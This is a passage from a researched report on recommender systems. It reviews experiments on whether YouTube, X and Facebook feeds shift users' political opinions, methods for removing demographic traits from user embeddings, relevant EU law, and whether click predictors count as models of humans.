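Opinions on the two policies barely moved. The experiments could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in one of the minimum wage experiments, where slanted lists shifted opinions to the right by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. Moderates' opinions did depend on which side the first video took, so the design was able to detect persuasion. In the fourth experiment, the researchers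 assigned some people to videos that became steadily more extreme, and again found little effect.

People watched for only 23 minutes on average. The results cast doubt on claims that YouTube radicalises most of its viewers, but Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from years of viewing, or effects on a few susceptible people. They also cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

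### Engagement and stated preferences

People don't always want more of what they engage with. Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured this gap on Twitter in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

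Overall, readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological one, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other party (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that party (0.17). Twitter's tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor measure of whether people were getting the political tweets they wanted.

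Milli and colleagues also sorted the same 20 or so tweets by how much each user wanted them. The top ten were less angry and partisan than Twitter's selection, but mainly because tweets from the other side had dropped out. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A recommender that followed people's stated wishes might therefore give them a more one-sided feed.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest one reason for the gap. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as tradition or caring for others. A language model then identified the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from the accounts a person followed tended to match that person's values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values that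 X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the person's own. In a second sample, this correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

Their explanation is that people often reply to posts they disagree with. Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, but replies showed almost no such pattern. According to documentation that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who replies to posts they disagree with would then see more of them. The evidence for this is thin, because the data on individual behaviour covered only 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 7% of actions were replies.

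If the explanation is right, it also applies to user embeddings. When a system trains on replies as positive responses, a reply moves the user's vector towards the post whether the post pleased or infuriated them. The embedding could then predict engagement well but describe what the person wants poorly.

Both studies compared feeds over a short period. They can show that a ranker serves people's existing preferences badly, but not that it changes those preferences.

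### Turning ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

To find out whether a feed changes attitudes, researchers have to vary it for longer and survey people afterwards. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* by moving some Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

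The people who switched spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. Yet their political knowledge, their views on issues and their hostility towards the other party didn't change significantly over the three months. *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* (Savchuk, 2023) reports that four studies of the 2020 election altered people's feeds on these platforms, and none significantly affected their political attitudes.

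For part of the study, Guess and colleagues were comparing chronological feeds with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues didn't account for them.

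### Turning ranking on at X

Switching an algorithm off may also reveal little if its earlier effects persist. To test this, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users of X in the summer of 2023 to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

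| | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithmic, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of all the political opinions in the survey by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, and that estimate is precise enough to rule out a shift back of 0.12. Neither change had a detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

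Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes partly from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and political activists, and fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appear in a chronological feed too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these people's chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. People who left the algorithmic feed didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

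Participants had chosen their own starting feed, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affect the comparison. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of it.

It's also unclear how deep the change went. A summary from the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. Someone who starts following a conservative activist may have acquired a new taste or just discovered a person they would always have liked.

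### Changing which posts rank highly

Other researchers have kept the ranked feed but changed the order of the posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder X users' feeds in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study. After three days with their normal feeds, some people spent a week seeing fewer posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, while others saw more. Each group had its own control group.

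People who saw fewer such posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees cooler. According to Northeastern University, the effect in the version that *Science* published in 2025 was 2 points in each direction. In short surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points, but these changes had disappeared by the final survey.

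One group saw 91% less of the hostile content than its controls and the other saw only 23% more, so we might have expected the reduction to have a much larger effect. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether it did, since the true effect of the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so we don't know how long the change in warmth lasted.

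A later experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit when they used a desktop browser. It ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives. One alternative moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion or curiosity, and down if they contained insults or outrage. Another added news from a range of credible sources.

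On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it widens in two and a half years at the long-term American rate. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

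The study had ten main outcomes, so one result that passes the usual 5% threshold could be due to chance. But all five alternatives moved hostility in the same direction, and two earlier experiments found effects of a similar size. Changing someone's whole feed could have a larger effect, because the extension had no control over what people saw on their phones.

### Slow and population-wide effects

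Most experiments would miss a shift of 0.03 standard deviations in three months. If a feed caused another shift of that size every three months, the total after five years would be 0.6 standard deviations, a large change. But the effect might level off. Stray and colleagues expect people to adjust to a new ranking within about three months, and they think their six-month experiment probably captured the full effect on the people in it.

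Experiments also miss any effect that reaches both groups. Suppose a ranking that favours angry posts leads politicians and journalists to write more of them. People with chronological feeds will see angrier posts too, because they follow some of the same accounts. The difference between the groups then leaves out this part of the effect, however long the experiment lasts. Milli et al. and Stray et al. both mention this problem. To measure such effects, researchers would have to change the feed for whole communities and compare them with others.

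### Did the platforms' systems optimise for these effects?

A recommender can change users' opinions even if its training didn't reward doing so. A myopic ranker can shift opinions as a by-product of showing people the posts they are most likely to click. X's feed may have moved people to the right because conservative posts got more replies, or because of the company's choices.

To show that the system had an incentive to change opinions, researchers would need evidence that people engaged more because their opinions had changed. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on increased both engagement and conservative opinions, but the feed could have caused each increase separately.

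Some results fit poorly with the idea that polarising people keeps them on a platform. In the six-month experiment, the less polarising feeds reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2, but increased use of X by 0.32. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. These results concern only political hostility, though, and a platform could still gain from changing people's tastes in music or shopping.

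### Displayed ratings and prices

Outside politics, some of the clearest evidence is about how seeing a system's prediction affects people's judgment of an item. In 2003 Dan Cosley and colleagues asked MovieLens users to re-rate films while the site displayed a predicted rating. Users' ratings moved towards the prediction, even when the researchers had deliberately made it too high or too low. In 2018 Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported that people would pay more for songs displayed with higher recommendations, which the researchers had assigned at random.

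These experiments show that a recommender can influence the data it later learns from, but not that anyone came to like a different kind of film or song, because a displayed number may affect only the judgement people make while looking at it.

### People who train their recommenders

Users also influence recommenders, since many change their behaviour to get better recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with 750 people and a music player they had built. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and gave people different accounts of how the system learned their tastes. Participants told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied on listening time.

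Some participants may have used the buttons only because the instructions mentioned them. But people who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't on almost every measure, which suggests that many were trying to improve what they would get. In a survey afterwards, nearly half described doing something similar on real platforms. Some ignore things they like so that the system won't show too many similar ones, and others keep separate accounts for different moods.

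This makes it risky to infer a change in taste from a log. If someone stops playing a favourite pop song so that the service won't suggest more like it, their user embedding may move just as it would if they had lost interest in pop music.

### The missing experiment

The experiments on X come closest to testing whether recommenders shift preferences, because they changed real feeds and asked users about attitudes beyond the feed. The YouTube and Twitter results are better evidence of how well a system serves the preferences people already have. None of these studies compared myopic with long-horizon training, so they can't test the prediction that a longer horizon gives a system more incentive to change what people want. Pinterest has tested longer-term rewards on live users, but its published results concern activity on Pinterest.

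A direct test would randomly assign users of one platform to two recommenders that differ only in whether they were trained to maximize immediate reward or reward over several months. Researchers would measure users' preferences off the platform before and during the test, and again after both groups had returned to the same feed. They could, for example, ask users to choose from a randomly ordered list of videos.

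If the long-horizon group's choices moved further towards content that produces more engagement, and stayed there after the test, that would be good evidence that the system had shifted people's preferences. If engagement rose but these choices didn't change, the system had more likely become better at serving their existing tastes.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, the researchers would need survey answers from about 17,000 people in each group, or fewer if they adjusted for each person's earlier answers. A large platform could easily survey that many people.

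## Can personal traits be removed without ruining the recommendations?

On small public datasets, researchers have removed most of the readable information about gender and age from user embeddings, but this usually made the recommendations somewhat worse. Deleting the age and gender fields isn't enough. Resheff and colleagues studied a film recommender that never had those fields, and a probe could still predict both traits from its user vectors better than chance. Other fields can also reveal a trait. Occupation, for example, partly predicts gender.

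Removing a trait that affects clicks must make predictions less accurate, because predictions made from a vector without the trait have the same average in every group, even if the groups click at different rates. The practical questions are how much accuracy is lost and whether the trait has really been removed.

### Training the vector to defeat a probe

Resheff and colleagues used adversarial training. They attached a probe for each trait to the user vectors while the recommender was still learning. The probe learns to predict gender or age group in the ordinary way. Its gradient shows how to change a user's vector to make the probe more accurate, and the training procedure reverses that gradient before applying it to the vector:

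$$p_u \leftarrow p_u - \alpha\left[\frac{\partial L_{\text{rec}}}{\partial p_u} - \lambda \sum_i \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial p_u}\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the penalty for bad recommendations, $L_i$ is the probe's penalty for getting trait $i$ wrong, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The first term moves the vector towards better recommendations, and the second moves it to increase the probe's errors. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary recommender.

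With $\lambda = 0.1$, the probes did about as well as always guessing the largest group:

| Numbers in each vector | Gender correct | Age group correct | Last film in top ten, ordinary training | Last film in top ten, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.3% | 34.3% | 3.05% | 2.88% |
| 20 | 71.5% | 34.0% | 3.00% | 2.04% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 34.6% | 2.65% | 2.22% |
| Always guess the largest group | 71.7% | 34.7% | | |

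The paper emphasises the shortest vectors, where removing personal traits lost only 6% of the successful recommendations. That loss is about ten people out of 6,040, so it could be due to chance. It also may not be typical, since the loss was 32% with vectors of 20 numbers and 16% with vectors of 50.

Trying to remove the traits more strongly sometimes made them easier to predict. With 50 numbers and $\lambda = 1$, a probe correctly predicted gender for 86.0% of users and age group for 70.3%, compared with 77.8% and 44.9% without any removal. Resheff and colleagues suspect that the learning rate was too high and training became unstable.

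The reversed gradient trains the vectors to make the current probe wrong, which they can do while still containing plenty of information about the trait. Suppose training moves all the men's vectors to the side where the probe predicts "woman", and all the women's vectors to the other side. The current probe is then always wrong, but a new probe trained on these vectors can learn which side is which and identify every user's gender correctly.

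The 86% doesn't look like a misprint, because a similar failure appeared seven years later. In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with adversarial training. On one music dataset, adversarial training raised the balanced accuracy of gender predictions from 0.72 to 0.98. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for each group, so guessing between two groups gives 0.5.

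### What a new probe can recover

Training that hides a trait from one probe may not hide it from others. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg found that a different classifier could still recover demographics from text representations when the probe used in training could not.

Resheff and colleagues therefore trained several other kinds of classifier on their protected vectors, and none noticeably beat guessing. However, they ran this check at $\lambda = 1$ with vectors of 10 numbers. That setting put the last film in the top ten for only 2.43% of users, a fifth fewer than ordinary training. They didn't report the same check for the setting that reduced accuracy less.

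Accuracy can also understate what a probe detects. When 72% of users are men, a probe may pick up some information about gender but still rarely predict "woman", so its accuracy stays near 72%. AUC would reveal that information. Using AUC, Vassøy and colleagues found that they could still recover some demographic information from models trained to hide it.

Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning*, tried to keep the recommendations, as well as the user vectors, from revealing personal traits. They trained a recommender against a neural network that guessed each person's traits from their vector, the items they had rated and the items the system was about to recommend.

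A later test suggests that this protection depended heavily on the attacker. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*, tried four other attackers on data from 943 MovieLens users. All four guessed age at least as well with the protected recommender as with an ordinary one. Most of the differences amounted to only a few of the about 189 people in the test set, but one attacker's score rose from 0.26 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect. An increase that large is hard to dismiss, even though Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

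One remedy is to use more probes. Vassøy and colleagues tested a method that edits a person's viewing history before the recommender uses it, adding or removing films to disguise their gender or age. After at most half of the permitted edits, the method switches to a second group of classifiers to find weaker clues that the first group missed. This usually hides more of the clues, but no number of failed probes can prove that none are left.

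### Matching the distributions

RAID, the method Feng and colleagues propose, is designed to bring the distributions of men's and women's vectors together during training. If the distributions matched exactly, no probe could do better than guessing, so the method doesn't depend on defeating a particular probe.

Suppose two women have the values 0 and 2 on one coordinate, and two men have 1 and 3. RAID would compute a central pair of values, 0.5 and 2.5, and pull each person towards the nearer one. Afterwards a value of 0.5 could belong to a woman or a man, but the two women would still differ from each other, as would the two men, and a recommender can use those differences.

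For real vectors, the penalty is

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \eta \sum_i W_2^2(P_i, P^*)$$

where $P_i$ is the distribution of vectors in group $i$, $P^*$ is the central distribution and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pull. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far the points in one distribution have to move to form the other. RAID places the centre closer to the larger groups, so that fewer people have to move far, and keeps it spread out, because squeezing everyone together would also erase their tastes. It starts with ordinary training and adds the second term once the vectors have begun to reflect people's behaviour.

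Feng and colleagues tested RAID with three recommenders on data about films, short videos and music. The largest dataset had 130,046 users. These are the gender results for MovieLens and for that largest dataset, from Last.fm:

| Data and recommender | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after | Held-out item in top ten before | Held-out item in top ten after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, deep matrix factorisation | 0.75 | 0.50 | 10.4% | 8.9% |
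| MovieLens, neural collaborative filtering | 0.75 | 0.50 | 10.6% | 9.8% |
| MovieLens, LightGCN | 0.70 | 0.50 | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| Last.fm, deep matrix factorisation | 0.71 | 0.49 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Last.fm, neural collaborative filtering | 0.72 | 0.50 | 10.7% | 10.4% |
| Last.fm, LightGCN | 0.73 | 0.64 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

Averaged across all datasets and traits, the share of users whose held-out item reached the top ten fell by 6.4% with RAID and 14.7% with adversarial training. On MovieLens, RAID also hid gender fairly well from eight other kinds of classifier, whose balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.53. The lowest score is slightly odd, because a classifier that is reliably wrong more than half the time is informative if you reverse its answers.

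The Last.fm results may understate how much removal harms recommendations. In a separate set of runs, apparently also on gender, all three recommenders got close to 0.50, but the held-out item reached the top ten for only 7% to 9.5% of users, a much larger loss than the table shows.

Some methods instead remove a trait from the finished vectors, without using the click data again. This can make recommendations much less accurate. The *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025) reports that one such method cut the top-ten hit rate of a simple MovieLens recommender from 63.5% to 49.9%. Feng and colleagues argue that removing the trait during training preserves more accuracy, but when they ran RAID both ways with similar protection, accuracy differed only slightly, at 15.5% during training and 15.0% afterwards.

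Both RAID and adversarial training require data on the trait for the users they train on. A platform that wanted to remove sexual orientation from its embeddings would first have to collect or guess many people's sexual orientation. RAID also works only on traits with separate categories, so a personality score would have to be divided into bands.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result. A procedure $f$ satisfies it at level $\epsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $O$,

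$$\Pr[f(D) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[f(D') \in O]$$

A small $\epsilon$ means the results would be almost equally likely without your record. Systems achieve this by adding random noise, and a smaller $\epsilon$ requires more noise.

Zhang and colleagues added noise in two places. The first was the list of facts about each user, which included age, gender and occupation. In their main experiment, the system picks eight facts at random, scrambles them and blanks out the rest. If gender is one of the eight, the marker for the user's actual gender survives half the time, and the marker for the other gender appears about 8% of the time. When only one marker appears, it is right 92% of the time.

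The second place was the training penalty, which Zhang and colleagues approximated with a polynomial before adding noise to the coefficients. The amount of noise needed grows roughly with the square of the user vector's length and shrinks as the training set gets larger.

The two guarantees differ greatly in strength. For the training penalty, $\epsilon$ was 0.4, so one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.5. For the user facts, $\epsilon$ was 20, so a scrambled profile could be up to $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as likely to come from one person as from another. That is hardly a guarantee, although the limit for each single fact is a more useful factor of 12.

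Even a strong privacy guarantee wouldn't hide a trait that can be inferred from general patterns. A model can learn that older people watch more gardening videos without relying on any one person's record, then use that pattern to estimate the age of anyone whose viewing history it is given.

The measured protection was modest. With lists of five recommendations, the attacker's score for gender fell from 0.85 to 0.76 and its score for age from 0.70 to 0.68. The recommender's top-five hit rate also fell, from 36.5% to 33.3%. Part of the original leak came from facts users had supplied, since the attacker's gender score was 0.81 against an ordinary recommender without those inputs. The attacker also saw each person's past ratings, and no change to the recommender can hide what those reveal.

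Adding noise directly to finished embeddings damaged recommendations much more. When Feng and colleagues tried it, hit rates fell by an average of 58%, and gender could often still be inferred from the embeddings.

### Deleting named directions

Sparse autoencoders may allow a more selective approach. Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that once the directions in an embedding have names, a company could find the sensitive ones and delete them. For example, it could set a person's weight on "new parent" to zero and rebuild the embedding from the other weights. Unlike RAID, this wouldn't require a list of users known to be parents.

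Kozaczuk and colleagues used the directions to find and describe groups of people, but didn't test whether deleting one hides a trait. It may not, because a trait such as gender is probably spread over many directions, most of them named after tastes, and deleting them all would delete the tastes too. The autoencoder also fails to reproduce 3% to 8% of the variation in the embeddings. If engineers add that remainder back to keep the recommendations accurate, any information it contains about the trait will survive.

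The closest experiment is by Alfasi and colleagues, who found six directions associated with women's clothing in a fashion recommender. Halving their strength reduced women's products from 53% to 52% of the recommendations for 50 users, and increasing it by half raised the share to 54%. About 97% of the recommended items stayed the same, so the directions had only a small effect on the ranking. The researchers didn't set the directions to zero or check whether a probe could still tell men from women.

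### Can susceptibility be removed?

Removing a trait harms recommendations more when the trait is closer to what the system predicts. Gender explains only part of a person's taste in films, so a recommender without it can still do fairly well. But susceptibility to a scam ad is nearly the same as the chance of responding to it.

Suppose half of all users have a 3.9% chance of responding to a scam ad and the other half have a 0.1% chance. If the user vector contains no information about which half a person belongs to, the system can do no better than predict 2% for everyone, so it can't personalise that ad at all. Resheff and colleagues make the general point that removing every factor related to people's choices from the vector would leave nothing to base recommendations on.

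For scams, that loss would be welcome. But the platform uses the same vector for many ads and videos, and the same information may help predict harmless choices. The platform could instead leave the vector unchanged and stop using it for a risky category, such as gambling ads. That works only for ads the platform can recognise, and scammers try to avoid detection.

For ordinary products, a user's susceptibility to an ad can differ from their chance of buying. Ann would probably have bought anyway, while the ad persuades Ben. In principle, a system could hide how much an ad changes someone's behaviour (their uplift) and still predict purchases to some extent. But both RAID and adversarial training need a label for each user, and engineers have only noisy estimates of each person's uplift.

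### What European law restricts

Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data. These categories, listed in the General Data Protection Regulation, are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identifies a person, health, and sex life or sexual orientation.

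Age, gender, personality and susceptibility aren't on the list. Article 28 separately bans ads based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

Neither law mentions user embeddings, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories broadly. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online. The court held that publishing the name of someone's partner counts as processing sensitive data, because the name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that data about visits to websites can be sensitive if they reveal something in one of the categories, whether or not the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it.

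By that reasoning, the ban could cover ads chosen with an embedding that reveals sexual orientation, even if nobody at the platform has looked for it. But both cases concerned specific pieces of data, such as a name or a website visit, and neither ruling set a minimum accuracy for an inference. Almost any record of behaviour correlates slightly with politics or health, so if a faint correlation were enough, the ban would cover nearly all personalised ads, which the Act otherwise allows.

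Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. The legal definition of profiling includes automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Ranking videos with a user embedding appears to fit that definition whatever traits the embedding contains, so nobody has to prove that it encodes anything sensitive. However, the protection applies only to people who choose the version without profiling, and Article 38 doesn't require the platform to delete their embeddings or stop computing them.

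## Are these models of humans, and did they arise as a side effect?

An ordinary click predictor is a model of humans in a broad sense, because it predicts how people will respond to what they see. A model of humans in a stricter sense would also represent what people want, what they believe and why they act, and nobody has published evidence that a deployed recommender does this. The models are only partly a side effect, because engineers deliberately gave each user a vector but didn't choose what training would store in it.

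### A broad definition

AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* for caution about advanced AI systems that contain human models. They use the term for models of preferences learned from what people say, do or approve of, and models of other parts of human thought and behaviour. One of their examples is a highly accurate machine-learning model that predicts whether people would say yes or no to descriptions of outcomes.

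A click predictor does something similar, with lower stakes, when it predicts whether a person will click on an item. It is less accurate than the model in the example, and a click isn't the same as approval. The Twitter users, for instance, engaged with political tweets they didn't want.

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures we use to evaluate it, such as asking for approval. They treat human models as models of those procedures. Counting clicks is a cruder procedure of the same kind, so a click predictor is plausibly a human model.

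But a spreadsheet of men's and women's average click rates would easily meet this standard too, since it would contain a little information about human behaviour. In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah of DeepMind suggested treating human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10 rather than a yes-or-no question. The spreadsheet would be near the bottom of such a scale, and the question is how far above it a user embedding belongs.

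### The case for a stricter definition

Someone could make a good tide table for a harbour from past measurements without knowing that the moon exists. The table would predict high water well until someone built a breakwater, and then nothing in it would help correct its errors.

On the stricter view, a model of a person should explain their clicks by their beliefs and goals, which a click predictor does not do. Its vectors summarise which past clicks go with which future clicks. For example, it can learn that people who buy prams often buy nappies without representing a baby or a parent's reasons for buying either.

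Knowing what people believe helps most in predicting their behavior when the belief is false. Suppose a video's title promises free concert tickets, but the video offers none. Someone who understood why people were clicking would expect the clicks to stop as soon as viewers learned the truth, while a table of correlations would keep predicting clicks until the log included enough cases of people ignoring the video.

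A good reply to this comes from *Machine Theory of Mind*, a 2018 paper on how machines might learn to understand other agents. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues point out that people understand each other without estimating the activity of anyone's neurons. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they judge such understanding by how useful it is for prediction and planning, not by how closely it matches the mechanism inside the other person's head. If a vector supported every prediction that knowledge of someone's beliefs would support, it would be hard to say what the vector was missing.

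The disagreement is then about which predictions a system can make, and we can test that with increasingly demanding questions. Can a probe recover a person's age, for example, from the user vector? If we change the part of the vector that encodes age, do the recommendations change? Do the system's predictions stay accurate when it starts showing people different things? Does it represent how a person will change, such as after they retire?

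### Why reading out a trait is weak evidence

Researchers have shown that probes can predict users' gender and age better than chance from the vectors of film recommenders. The best evidence for personality comes from compressed Facebook Likes, and there is hardly any evidence for mood.

A probe is trained separately from the recommender, so it may combine weak signals in a way the recommender never does. Suppose a user's vector is (0.4, 0.3, 2.0), and the third number is high for older people and low for younger ones. If the third number in every item's vector is zero, the user's third number adds nothing to any score. A probe could read age from it perfectly, but the recommendations would stay the same if it changed from 2.0 to −2.0.

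Large neural networks can carry leftover information like this, so researchers have to test whether a recommender uses it by changing the information and checking whether the output changes.

### Steering a recommender

Several teams have done this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions, or features, that people can inspect. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to predict the next film in people's histories, without giving it genres or any other description of the films. They then trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the transformer's internal vectors. Some features matched genres, and others responded to Japanese anime, films from the 1980s, or the *Star Wars* series.

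They then set one feature to a chosen value, rebuilt the vector and ran the rest of the network. One user's recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers. Setting the science fiction feature to 2 added several science fiction films, and setting it to 5 filled the list with them, although action and thriller were still among the most common genres. Another user's list contained only science fiction. Setting the feature to 0 removed some of those films, and −2 removed them all.

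The result at 0 is the most informative. The feature never takes negative values on its own and rarely gets as high as 5, so extreme settings show only that the direction *can* affect the output. Setting the feature to 0 removes something the network had computed for that user, and the recommendations changed, which is good evidence that the network was using it.

The same pattern held across users for all five genres the team tested. As they raised a feature's value from −10 to 10, its genre's share of the top ten rose steadily. Values between −2 and 2 usually reduced accuracy by less than 10%, while values beyond 5 in either direction could reduce it a lot.

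The team also compared these features with ordinary probes trained on genre labels. The probes detected genres much better, with an average correlation of 0.70 against 0.44 for the best features, but steering with the probes worked about as well as steering with the features.

Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, steered user embeddings more directly. They inserted an autoencoder into the middle of a recommender, between the part that turns a person's history into a vector and the part that turns the vector into scores. The autoencoder's features serve as knobs, and turning one up mixes it into the person's profile:

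$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,\bar z + \alpha\, e_j$$

Here $\bar z$ is the user's usual mixture of features, $e_j$ is the chosen feature alone, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. One user had watched 33 films, many of them Hollywood classics and musicals. With $\alpha$ at 0.15, the "David Lynch" knob added *Mulholland Drive*. The "love story" knob added *Titanic*, but also *The Sound of Music* and *Casablanca*, which suited the user's existing taste.

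Turning up features to change which films were recommended worked for one type of recommender and failed for another. The team had labelled the features with tags that viewers had given to films, by finding the feature that best represented each tag. In the second recommender, the same features best matched many different tags, and turning them up didn't bring in the intended films at all. Choosing the feature most specific to each tag helped only partly. A feature can therefore have a sensible label and still give no control over what the label describes.

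### Film properties and personal traits

Nearly all of these features describe films rather than people. Klenitskiy and colleagues' science fiction feature becomes active when the network processes a science fiction film in someone's history, so turning it up is probably a bit like adding a science fiction film that the person has just watched. Spišák and colleagues' knobs act on a summary of the whole history, so they are more like tastes. A taste for David Lynch is a fact about a person, but it can be inferred almost directly from the list of films they watched.

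Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, came a little closer to a general trait. They created synthetic users who had watched either only popular items or only unpopular ones, and looked for the features that differed most between the two groups. Adjusting those features spread recommendations more evenly over the catalogue. On a film dataset, the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every film gets equal exposure, fell from 0.749 to 0.668. Random noise that reduced accuracy by about the same amount lowered the index only to 0.739, so the effect depended on changing the right features. A preference for the mainstream is arguably a character trait, although the aim was to give neglected films more exposure. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) applies the same idea to popularity bias.

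I know of no published experiment that has changed the age, personality or mood encoded in a user embedding and measured the effect on recommendations. The closest published test of a demographic trait is the fashion experiment by Alfasi and colleagues, which altered the products' vectors but not the shoppers', and barely changed the share of women's clothing.

Such an experiment would also be hard to interpret, because the direction a probe finds for age may mostly represent a taste for gardening. It would show that the model represents age itself only if a change along that direction affected recommendations in ways that the person's known tastes don't explain.

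### Do the predictions hold when the system shows different things?

A click predictor may fail after the recommender changes what it shows. Suppose Carl clicks 10% of whatever is at the top of the page and 2% of whatever is at the bottom, and the old system always put football at the top and jazz at the bottom. A model that ignores position will estimate that Carl clicks 10% of football items and 2% of jazz items, even though the difference comes entirely from position. If a new system swaps the two, both estimates will be wrong by a factor of five.

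Many rankers take position into account, but other influences, such as who saw an item and when, are harder to remove. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) contrasts recommender logs with data from the website Upworthy, which tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers, so a difference in clicks reflects only the wording.

*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) states the requirement precisely. A model resists exposure bias if, with unlimited data, it would rank items in the same order whatever mix of items the earlier system had shown. The mix includes which items were shown together, because a decent video gets fewer clicks when it always appears next to a very popular one.

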